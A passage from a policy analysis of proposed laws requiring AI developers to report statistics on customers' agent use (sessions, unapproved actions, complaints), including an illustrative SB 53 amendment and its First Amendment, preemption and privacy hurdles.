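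Two Democrats, Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, and two Republicans, Katie Britt and James Lankford, sponsored the newest Senate bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported that the bill would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Gold's description doesn't specify whether the companies would have to disclose anything about how their AI is used.

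In an earlier letter, which Sen. Britt's office published, the same four senators compared model and system cards to nutrition labels and wrote that companies must "continue to monitor their model performance" and publicly disclose new developments in security and user safety. A law along those lines would cover the period after release, which SB 53's transparency report does not. But it would still focus on how a model performs, and a company could describe new safety problems without counting sessions or approvals.

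Anthropic has also circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes Politico's report on its contents. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess a company and its frontier models, and would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk of the kinds the draft lists. The summary mentions no duty to report customers' use. Evaluators might see usage records during an assessment, depending on the access the draft gives them.

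Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised a revision after safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

### The bills after the November elections

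None of these bills appears to have come to a vote in either chamber. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. A member would have to reintroduce it.

Public records show little progress on the bills before the elections. LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* lists the bill's referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, on the day it was introduced, as the latest action. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* lists Moran's bill as "Introduced". The Hawley–Warner bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in November 2025, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). Anthropic's draft has no public sponsor.

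Democrats won both chambers in November and will choose the committee chairs from January. This may help the bill led by Beyer, a Democrat, while Obernolte and Moran would be in the minority. The FRONTIER Act's bipartisan sponsorship gives it a reasonable chance of returning in some form. President Trump would still have to sign any bill, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override a veto.

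New proposals may also replace the old ones. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. If the Senate starts from that framework, routine data on customers' agents could again fall outside the law's main subject.

Neither bill would produce usage data soon, even if Congress passed it quickly. If H.R. 8094 became law in March 2027, the FTC would have until March 2028 to write the rules, which would apply 90 days later. If the FRONTIER Act became law on the same day, its incident channel would open by September 2027, but verification would take longer. A company might not have to retain a verifier until a year after the first licence was issued, and the first report could come six months after that. If the Under Secretary issued the first licence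 at the end of 2027, a verifier might not report on a company's agents until the middle of 2029.

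## What wording would require reports on agent use?

No published draft law appears to require developers to report statistics on how customers use agents. The closest proposals are recommendations from advocacy groups and researchers, not statutory text, and most concern how developers use AI inside their own companies. Someone drafting a law on customers' use of agents could still borrow a good deal from them, and from two existing laws that require technology companies to count something and report the total.

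### Proposals about use

The most specific proposal is from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticised SB 53 as a model for federal law. ARI's blueprint *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) would require developers to report to the federal government how far AI has automated their research. The requirement would cover any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

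ARI borrowed the timetable from US securities law, under which listed companies file a report every quarter and an extra one when something important happens. A developer would file quarterly, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in how much of its research AI performs. The quarterly filing would contain:

- the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work in each of four categories of research activity
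- the state of human review, judged against a fixed test of meaningful oversight
- the rate at which people check the AI's work, such as the share of autonomous outputs that someone examined
- the developer's own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours the AI's work was worth, but only as a supplement to figures that an auditor could check

SB 53 uses the phrase "meaningful human oversight" without defining it, but ARI lists conditions for it. People must be able to intervene before the AI's output enters the wider workflow, and must actually do so. They need enough information to verify that the system is safe, and the review rules must keep them in control of the system's decisions. The output must also be small and slow enough for them to assess each action. This last condition would be very useful for customers' agents, since someone who has to approve 600 actions an hour has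 six seconds for each.

The filings would be confidential. The government would publish a yearly report with combined figures, and developers would publish summaries only for the safety, evaluation and oversight category, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive than the others. A regulator that doubted a filing could examine the records behind it. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not merely for making a truthful disclosure.

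In October, ARI returned to the subject with a framework that would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That is still the developer's own use of AI. The August blueprint applies its safety standards to models that customers use and would have developers keep publishing risk reports after release, but it does not list usage figures among the reports' contents. ARI calls the blueprint a statement of its legislative aims and says its support for any bill will depend on the wording.

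Other proposals also focus on what happens inside the company. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends in *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* that companies publish information about trends and risks in the automation of AI research, and that Congress require transparency about how they manage those risks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single standard for reports on internal use that would serve California, New York and the EU. These proposals probably focus on internal use because of worry that AI will speed up its own development. Internal records are also easier to demand because they do not expose any customer's business.

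Two essays from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describe disclosures that would cover customer use only as a single figure. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. The aim is to make a deliberate slowdown in AI development enforceable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a sample disclosure in which 64% of computing power goes to research on more capable models and 19% to serving customers. Readers could not tell from the 19% figure how much of that computing power agents used or how many agents worked unsupervised.

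#### Research on customers' agents

Researchers who do write about customers' agents say much less about what a report should contain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the EU AI Act relies largely on reports companies make before putting a product on the market, and that later periodic updates may not contain what regulators need. It favours continuing visibility into how agents behave in practice. It also warns that more detailed rules are not enough on their own, because regulators need the capacity to use what they receive. The warning is fair, given the AI Office's small staff, though a short table of figures takes far less staff time to read than a long narrative report.

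*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the data used to monitor a model after release into three groups: data about where companies have integrated the model and how much they use it, data about use inside a particular application, and data about impacts and incidents. In the invented case, a count of requests to the model belongs to the first group, the 12% of sessions without step-by-step approval to the second, and the deleted database to the third. One company holds all three kinds of data only because it sells both the model and the agent.

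Customers could also report problems themselves. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes systems that gather many people's reports about an AI product and look for patterns in them. Through such a system, the customer whose database was deleted could report it without the developer's cooperation. The paper mostly calls on researchers, activists and policymakers to develop these systems. Like incident reports, complaints alone would not show how many sessions there were in total.

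An Australian proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), would register every AI agent and attribute its unlawful conduct to the person or company that deployed it. The register would help victims find out who is responsible for an agent, but it would not record how much the agent is used.

Lawmakers may have reason to require usage figures before they decide what to do about agents. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. A duty to report a few numbers would ease that dilemma because it would produce evidence without stopping companies from selling their products.

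### Two laws that already require counts

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, and the EU's Digital Services Act both require companies to report figures on what happens on their services. SB 243 covers chatbots designed to meet people's social needs through a continuing, humanlike relationship, and the Digital Services Act covers online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks.

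| | SB 243 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the company counts | Times it referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year | Average monthly active users in the EU over the past six months |
| How often it reports | Yearly, from July 2027 | At least every six months |
| Who receives the number | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data online | The public, on the company's own site or app |

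Under SB 243, an operator reports how often its own software sent someone a referral, without having to estimate how many of its users are suicidal. A company could likewise count an agent's requests for approval without judging anyone's state of mind. SB 243 also limits the report to the listed items and bars personal information about users, which helps keep the reporting duty from growing into surveillance.

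However, SB 243 does not require operators to report how many users they have. An operator that made 50,000 referrals might have a million users, or one referral for every 20, or it might have 100 million, or one for every 2,000. A company that got better at detecting suicidal messages would also report more referrals and might look worse as a result.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the kind of total that SB 243 lacks. Companies have reason to dispute this total, because a platform with at least 45 million users in the EU can be placed under the strictest rules. Regulators can ask a company to explain its calculation. In *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the online fashion retailer argued that only some of its customers counted, because the rest had bought from Zalando itself and not from the outside sellers on its platform. The EU's General Court rejected the argument.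 Zalando could not show which of its more than 83 million users had seen the outside sellers' information, so the Commission was entitled to count them all. A law on agents could likewise treat a session as unapproved unless the company can show that someone approved it.

Fixed definitions matter as much as the duty to report. The G7 countries back a voluntary system, the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, in which organisations describe how they manage the risks of advanced AI. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, found that the framework's flexibility helped a wide range of organisations take part in the first round but made their reports hard to compare. That trade-off is reasonable for a voluntary system, but a compulsory one doesn't need to attract participants, so the law can require a single format.

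### What to count

#### Agents and sessions

It is safer to define an "agent" by what the product does, which is to take a series of actions with tools in pursuit of a goal, than by what its model can do or how it is marketed. A definition based on the model's abilities would cover nearly every current model, including one that a customer uses only for chat. A definition based on marketing would let a company avoid the reporting requirement by calling its agent an assistant.

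Even this would cover a chatbot that runs two web searches before answering a question about the weather. A drafter can address that by listing consequential actions, such as running code, deleting data or moving money, and requiring a count of the sessions that include at least one. Suppose that 500,000 of the two million sessions in the invented case only read files and answered questions. Without them, the 240,000 sessions that lacked step-by-step approval would be 16% of the total instead of 12%. Both percentages are accurate, so the law should require reports to give both the total number of sessions and the number that included a consequential action.

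The law also needs to define when a session begins and ends. Otherwise, one company could start a new session whenever the user types something, and another could keep a session open for a month. If each agent counted separately, one unattended session in which a lead agent started 20 helpers overnight would count as 21. The simplest rule is to count everything that follows from one starting instruction as a single session until the agent has been idle for a set time. Agents that never go idle, such as one that watches a server all year, need a daily cut-off.

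#### Approvals and interruptions

Counting by session and counting by action can give opposite impressions. If a person approves all ten actions an agent takes in each of nine sessions, and the agent takes 910 actions without approval in a tenth, then 10% of the sessions but 91% of the actions lacked approval. The session figure is easier for the public to understand, and a few very busy customers can't determine the result. The action figure is a better guide to how much work agents do unsupervised. A short law can probably use only one of these measures, and sessions are the better choice if the required reports also break them down by kind of action.

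Reporting five kinds of agent action would be enough for a start: running code, changing or deleting stored data, sending messages to other people, moving money and signing in to accounts. Asking for the names of the tools would be a mistake because there are thousands of them, the list changes constantly, and a tool's name can reveal what a customer's business is doing.

The report should include the number of times people interrupt agents, because Anthropic's study showed that approval figures can be misleading without it. People interrupt agents for many reasons, so the number is mainly useful for tracking one product over time.

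None of these measures would include the deleted database. The law could cover such cases by requiring companies to report the number of customer complaints that an agent had destroyed data or lost money. The count would include some mistaken complaints and miss customers who never complain. But the company would not have to decide whether a loss was "serious" or whether a model was out of control, as it must under the existing incident rules.

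ARI would put the broad categories of the filings it proposes in the statute and leave the measurement rules to a regulator. That approach would also suit reports on agents, since the products change faster than legislators can amend a law. California would need an extra clause to do this, because SB 53 gives Cal OES almost no power to make regulations.

### Who reports, how often and to whom

The developer is the obvious choice to report on agents it sells itself, because it has the records. It is harder to decide who should report on agents that other companies, such as HubSpot, build on its model, because those companies usually hold the approval records.

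Legislators could extend the reporting duty to every company that sells agents. That would fit poorly in SB 53, because the legislature's findings, as reproduced by AGORA, include a concern about burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A separate law could set a threshold by number of users, as the Digital Services Act does for its strictest rules. It would also give regulators information about the market that no model developer could provide.

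Agent use is even harder to report for models with downloadable weights, because their developers have no logs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggested collecting adoption figures from the companies that host models, which would help where a host exists. Embedding identifiable patterns in a model's output might help trace individual incidents, though *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that researchers have yet to work out how to balance traceability with privacy. Neither approach would show whether a person on a private machine was approving an agent's actions.

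Quarterly reporting seems about right. A yearly average would have hidden both the rise and the partial reversal in Anthropic's figures on the longest runs. California also requires large frontier developers to submit their summaries of internal risk quarterly by default. ARI's extra filing within four business days makes less sense here, because usage changes every day and companies would argue about which changes were material.

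The reports could go to a state office, the public or both. Competitors learn much less from a percentage than from a session count, so the public could see each developer's percentages while only the office saw the counts. If only two developers reported, each could subtract its own figure from a published industry total and learn the other's. With three, no company could do this alone.

### An illustrative amendment to SB 53

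The text below is an illustration that puts these choices together. No legislator or organisation has proposed it.

> The following illustrative wording would be added to Section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code:
>
> (g) (1) Within 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, a large frontier developer shall send the Office of Emergency Services the following figures for each agent that it or an affiliate offers to third parties:
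>
> (A) The number of sessions.
>
> (B) The number of sessions in which the agent took a consequential action.
>
> (C) The number of sessions in which the agent took a consequential action without a person's approval.
>
> (D) The figures in (B) and (C) for each kind of consequential action.
>
> (E) The number of sessions in which a person interrupted the agent.
>
> (F) The number of complaints that the agent destroyed data or caused a financial loss, divided between the sessions counted in (C) and all others.
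>
> (2) "Agent" means a product or service in which a frontier model takes a series of actions with software tools to pursue a goal. "Consequential action" means running code, changing or deleting stored data, sending a message to another person, moving money or signing in to an account. "Session" means everything an agent does, including through other agents it directs, from the instruction or event that starts it until it has been idle for 30 minutes or until 24 hours have passed, whichever comes first.
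>
> (3) The developer shall record what it needs to calculate these figures and keep those records for two years. Its reports shall not contain personal information or the content of any session.
>
> (4) Within 60 days of receiving the reports, the Office shall publish, for each developer, the figure in (C) as a percentage of (A) and of (B). It shall publish totals for all developers if at least three report. The rest of each report is exempt from the California Public Records Act.
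>
> (5) The Office may update the definitions in this subdivision by regulation.

Paragraph (3) is included because a duty to report only existing figures would give companies a reason not to keep records. The EU's power to request information has this weakness. The exemption in paragraph (4) is necessary because SB 53's exemption covers only the reports it lists.

The amendment needs no penalty clause, because SB 53 already penalizes a large developer that fails to send the state a required document. The developer also could not redact figures as trade secrets, since the right to redact applies to documents that developers publish, and under this text the state office would publish the figures.

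### The invented case under the amendment

The company that sells the coding agent would have 30 days after the quarter to file something like this, assuming that a person interrupted the agent in 100,000 sessions:

| Figure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sessions | 2,000,000 |
| Sessions with a consequential action | 1,500,000 |
| Sessions with a consequential action that nobody approved | 240,000 |
| Sessions that a person interrupted | 100,000 |
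| Complaints of lost data or money | 1, from a session without approval |

If the customer complained about the database, Cal OES would have all three facts that existing laws do not require the company to report. It could work out that the agent had caused one known loss in 240,000 sessions without full approval and none in the others. The public would see the 12% and the 16%, and also the industry's total number of complaints if at least two other developers filed.

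The filings would be even more useful after a few quarters, when they could show changes over time. If customers gradually stopped approving actions and the 12% rose to 40%, SB 53 as it stands would not require developers to report it. The amendment would make the change public within about 90 days of the end of the quarter.

#### Complying while revealing little

The amendment has a loophole because it does not define "approval". Suppose that in 200,000 of the 240,000 sessions, the agent showed the user a plan, and the user clicked "go ahead" and left for the night. The company's lawyers could reasonably decide that the click approved everything in the plan. The company would then report 40,000 sessions without approval, and the published figure would fall from 12% to 2%. It could do this without lying, even though customers were supervising their agents exactly as before.

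Reports can satisfy a law's wording but tell officials very little. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, warns that SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal risk may become a formality. Numbers are less prone to this than prose, but only when the law defines what they measure.

Two further sentences in paragraph (2) would close the hole:

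> **This wording is only an illustration.** "Approval" means a person's decision to allow one particular action, made after the agent proposes it and before the agent takes it. Approving a plan or granting a standing permission does not count as approving the actions that follow. If the developer cannot determine whether a person approved an action, it shall count the action as unapproved.

The company would have to go back to reporting 240,000 unapproved sessions. It could fairly complain that this figure combines careful customers who read a plan with those who read nothing, so the report should also state how many of the unapproved sessions began with an approved plan. Here that would be 200,000, and readers could judge how reassuring that is.

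Under a stricter definition, a company could bring the percentage down by making its agent ask permission for everything, and customers would soon learn to approve requests without reading them. One remedy, based on ARI's condition about time, is to report the median number of seconds between an agent's request and the person's answer. This would not deal with an agent that writes a script containing 50 commands and asks for permission to run it, because one click would count as one approval whether or not the customer had read the script.

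The reported numbers also need checking, and the illustrative text does not add the systematic verification that Americans for Responsible Innovation found missing from SB 53. An independent auditor, like the ones Lifland proposes for computing power, could check them cheaply once a year by drawing a random sample of sessions and looking only at the approval records, without opening any customer's code. If the company reported unapproved actions in 2% of sessions but the correct figure under the stricter definition was 12%, a sample of 1,000 sessions would contain about 120 with an unapproved action, compared with the roughly 20 implied by the company's figure.

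## What legal obstacles would a usage-reporting duty face?

An American state that adopted something like the illustrative amendment would face three objections: that the law compels companies to speak, that federal law overrides it, and that the reports compromise customers' privacy. The free-speech objection is the most serious for now, because courts have already blocked parts of other disclosure laws on that ground. No federal statute yet bars states from requiring reports about AI, though the FRONTIER Act would bar many such requirements. Privacy law mainly limits how a developer may produce the figures, and puts few limits on reporting the totals.

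### Compelled speech

A duty to publish or file information regulates speech, so a company can challenge it under the First Amendment. Courts use one of three tests, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) set out in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
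- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, which is roughly speech connected with buying and selling. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the easiest to pass. It covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, as long as they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

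The outcome therefore depends largely on whether a court regards a required figure as a commercial fact or as an opinion the state has compelled.

#### Social media reports and climate reports

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made large social media companies send the Attorney General reports on how they moderate content. The companies had to state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how many posts in each category they had flagged and acted on. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied strict scrutiny and blocked these requirements. It suggested that the state could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies, but objected that the reports made companies address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

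The ruling covered the counts as well as the definitions, so a developer could cite it to show that a duty to report numbers does not automatically survive a legal challenge. But counting hate speech requires a company to first decide what hate speech is, which is much more contested than whether an agent deleted a file.

The same court ruled on emissions reports on 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, and the decision is a closer guide to usage figures. Judges split a pair of California climate laws according to the kind of information each part required:

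| Required information | Court's view | Result for now |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from a company's own operations and from the energy it buys (Scopes 1 and 2) | Commercial speech that probably passes intermediate scrutiny | Companies must report |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and others (Scope 3) | Noncommercial speech that probably fails strict scrutiny | Not enforceable while the case continues |
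| Assessments of climate-related financial risk | Noncommercial speech that probably fails strict scrutiny | Not enforceable while the case continues |

According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority stressed that no company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk assessments failed because they called for predictions and value judgements about a politically contested subject. Companies could have met the Scope 3 duty only by collecting data from others or estimating, and the court thought neither method would be accurate enough to justify the burden.

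The ruling is preliminary, one judge partly dissented, and WilmerHale expects further review. The trial court must also decide whether the rest of the emissions law can stand without Scope 3. A usage law should therefore state that each required figure is severable, so that the others remain in force if a court strikes one down.

#### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's AB 2013 has required AI developers since January 2026 to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued just before the law took effect, and on 4 March District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. He reasoned that the summaries are commercial speech because they help people choose between models, in a passage reproduced by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). But he declined to use the *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has rarely applied it outside misleading advertising.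 Sokhansanj and Arnold add that Bernal thought it too early to tell whether the law asks for more than necessary, and that xAI might still win later.

xAI told the Ninth Circuit that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California's brief called the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The judges heard the appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

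At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. A usage law would make that question harder to answer. If a state may require both training sources and session counts because buyers might find them useful, it could presumably also require sales by region and staff turnover. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues instead that free-speech values favour giving governments room to require accurate information about commercial products. A workable limit between these positions would let a state require facts about how a product behaves when customers use it, if the state can explain what a buyer or investor would do with them.

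#### Which usage figures are safest

| Figure | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agent sessions on the developer's own servers | Commercial speech | A fact about the company's own operations, like Scope 1 |
| Share of sessions without approval, from the developer's own records | Probably commercial speech | Customers decide whether to approve, but the developer's product asks them and records the answer |
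| Number of complaints about lost data or money | Probably commercial speech | The company counts complaints and need not agree with them |
| Approvals inside products that other companies build on the model | Probably strict scrutiny | Other companies hold the data, as with Scope 3 |
| Share of sessions with "adequate" oversight, or used for "harmful" purposes | Probably strict scrutiny | The company must make a contested judgement, as in *X Corp.* |
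| Forecast of the risk from unattended use | Probably strict scrutiny | A prediction, like the climate-risk assessments |

The second row is the most open to dispute. A developer would argue that approval is the customer's conduct, and that reporting it is like reporting a supplier's emissions. The state could reply that the court let California require companies to report Scope 2 emissions, and those also come from someone else's power station. The developer would also have exact records, so the court's worry about estimates would not apply.

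A developer might fairly add that nobody chooses a coding agent based on how often strangers approve its actions. The complaint figure is therefore important, because a buyer would want to know how often an agent destroys customers' data. The session and approval figures show how common the complaints are relative to use. However, Sokhansanj and Arnold think judges may be more cautious about disclosures that suggest a product is harmful, as complaint counts might, than about those that explain how it works.

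Even under intermediate scrutiny, a state needs evidence. In the climate case, the court credited studies finding that mandatory reporting of Scope 1 and 2 emissions cut those emissions by about 7% to 8%. It rejected the state's claim that it was preventing misleading statements, because the record did not support that claim. Legislators proposing usage reports could cite Anthropic's study of Claude Code as evidence that buyers cannot tell from a product's settings how closely people supervise it. But no one has yet shown that publishing usage figures makes agents safer.

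The illustrative amendment would need some changes to survive a legal challenge. Its rule that a developer must count an action as unapproved whenever it cannot tell resembles the approach the EU's court accepted in the Zalando case, but in the United States a company could object that the state was making it publish a figure it believed to be false. Reporting those sessions separately as unknown would fix this. A company could also object that the definition of approval imposes the state's own view of good supervision, since it excludes approving a plan. A plainer label, such as "sessions in which a person confirmed each consequential action", would describe the same fact without implying that other sessions were careless. Developers should also be free to publish an explanation beside the number.

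A duty to report usage figures would still raise a First Amendment question if the figures were filed in confidence. In *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit treated drug-price reports to an Oregon agency as commercial speech and upheld the reporting duty under intermediate scrutiny. Buyers would not see confidential reports, so the state would have to justify the duty by its need to oversee the industry.

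New York's financial regulator would probably face a more favorable court if it required usage figures under the RAISE Act. In 2009, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, applied *Zauderer* when it upheld New York City's rule requiring chain restaurants to post calorie counts. A session count is about as neutral as a calorie count, but a rule requiring judgements about risk would lose that advantage.

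#### Trade secrets

Companies also argue that forcing them to disclose a trade secret takes their property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Judge Bernal was not persuaded, partly because xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

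A developer challenging a usage law could describe its secret more precisely, for example as the number of agent sessions it sold last quarter. To protect that information, the illustrative amendment sends the counts to the state and publishes only percentages. *Stolfi* also helps the state, because the court found that the drug makers had not supported their claim for compensation.

### Federal preemption

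Federal law preempts, or overrides, state law when Congress says so or when the two conflict. Congress has considered and rejected broad preemption of state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

#### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order. The order, dated 11 December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, including those that may compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the Constitution. The order threatened some states' broadband funding and asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a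 federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. The Justice Department would have to convince a court that the law breaches the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Its natural argument against a reporting duty would be the free-speech argument xAI is already making. The FCC would need authority over AI developers, which is hard to find in statutes written for telephone, broadcasting and cable companies. No court appears to have ruled on a challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

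Federal lawyers could also argue that a state usage law burdens interstate commerce, since the illustrative amendment counts every session a developer sells, including those in Texas or Germany. This argument has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A state could avoid most of the dispute by counting only sessions from customers with billing addresses in the state, though the figure would be less complete.

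#### The Great American AI Act draft

The discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have had almost no effect on state usage-reporting requirements. Section 121 of *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. It defines development as what a developer does before deployment, which excludes customers' sessions, and expressly preserves state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, including the offering and use of AI products.

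A duty to report internal use would have been easier to challenge. When engineers use an unreleased agent to help train its successor, the successor has not yet been deployed, so a company could argue that requiring reports on that work regulates development. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law most, and warned that many state laws do not neatly separate development from deployment.

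#### The FRONTIER Act

The bill that followed in July bars state requirements by subject, and that bar covers usage data much more easily. Section 9 of the U.S. House text prohibits states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The first area includes disclosures to a state or the public about the "deployment" of a model, where they relate to assessing, monitoring, communicating or reducing catastrophic risk.

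The illustrative amendment would probably fall within that area, because it is in a chapter of California law about catastrophic risk and its figure on unapproved actions bears directly on that risk. A rule under New York's section 1429 probably would too.

California might do better by putting the same duty in a consumer-protection statute whose stated aim is to help businesses choose between agents. The disclosures would then not have to relate to catastrophic risk. The bill also preserves state consumer-protection rules on how deployers and users employ AI, as long as those rules put no duties on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release. A usage report concerns none of these. The developer would argue that the state had relabelled a safety rule, and a court would look at the purpose of the figures. The consumer-protection aim would also help the state's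 First Amendment argument, which is stronger when the information serves buyers.

The complaint figure is at greater risk of being barred, wherever a state puts it. The bill's section on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and, unlike the section on transparency, does not limit them to catastrophic risk. Read literally, it could bar a state from asking a developer how many customers' databases its agent had deleted. The state's best argument for a narrower reading is that the section is headed "Frontier AI incident reporting" and gives examples such as stolen weights and loss of control.

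The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether existing laws would survive, since a state might argue that SB 53 imposes old obligations. But the bill also forbids states to "enforce" barred requirements, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. A usage-reporting duty passed after the bill became law would be new on any reading.

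States could still require usage reports in two ways, however a court ruled on the rest. They may set terms for their own purchases of AI, so California could require reports from any company that sells agents to its agencies. They may also regulate companies that are "solely" deployers. This exception is narrow because the bill counts anyone who trains or owns an AI model as a developer, even if it is a small model for internal use. A business software company that builds its agents on OpenAI's model could fall outside the exception if it also trained a spam filter.

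The case for preemption in section 9 is that companies should not have to file different reports in every state. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents the bill as a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. This argument has force for usage data, because if three states defined a session in three ways, a developer would publish three different percentages for the same quarter. The argument is weaker when the federal law requires no usage figures, because there would be no federal standard for the states to disturb. Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that preemption would take effect immediately and never expire, while the federal verification system would take years to set up.

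### Privacy and customers' confidences

Different rules apply to publishing a usage total and to processing the records behind it. A total such as two million sessions identifies nobody, but the developer has to process individual records to calculate it. Those records may show what a named programmer did and when, or contain a client's source code.

#### The European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would not restrict publishing a genuine usage total, because it does not cover information that cannot be linked to a person, but it does apply to the usage logs behind it. A company needs a legal basis for processing those logs. A legal obligation can serve as that basis only if it arises under EU or member-state law, so a duty created in California would not qualify. The company would have to rely on another basis, such as its own legitimate interests, and show that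 these outweighed users' rights. The GDPR does treat statistics favourably if the company takes safeguards such as removing names.

Under the GDPR, a developer that runs an agent for a business customer such as a bank usually handles the bank's personal data as a "processor", which may act only on the bank's instructions unless EU or member-state law requires otherwise. Those instructions may not cover counting the bank's sessions for a Californian regulator. The developer would need a contract clause allowing the count, or would have to leave European customers out of it. A Californian law limited to Californian customers would largely avoid the problem.

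Software that runs on the customer's machine, as many coding agents do, also comes under the EU's ePrivacy rules. These generally require consent before a company collects information from someone's device, unless the collection is strictly necessary for a service the person asked for. An agent has to register a click on "approve" to work, but it can work without sending a record of the click to its developer. An EU law requiring usage figures could address both difficulties by creating the legal obligation and specifying what software may send back.

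#### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law for businesses. California's Consumer Privacy Act excludes aggregate information from its definition of personal information and does not stop companies from complying with other laws. The federal Stored Communications Act restricts what some online services may tell the government about a subscriber. How far it covers AI developers is unsettled, but a usage total that names no subscriber would very probably fall outside it.

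Constitutional limits matter more when a government demands individual records. In 2019, a federal judge blocked a New York City law that required Airbnb and similar platforms to give the city detailed monthly data on hosts and their listings, finding that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. Usage reports that ask for totals and exclude personal information are far less intrusive. Verifying the reports is more sensitive, because even an auditor who samples only approval records must look at individual sessions. Removing names from the sample would make this much less intrusive.

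Courts have accepted, under controlled conditions, disclosures much more revealing than usage figures. In the copyright litigation brought by *The New York Times* and others, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order. Only the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts could see those conversations, whereas a usage law could make its figures public.

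#### Contracts, and the limits of totals

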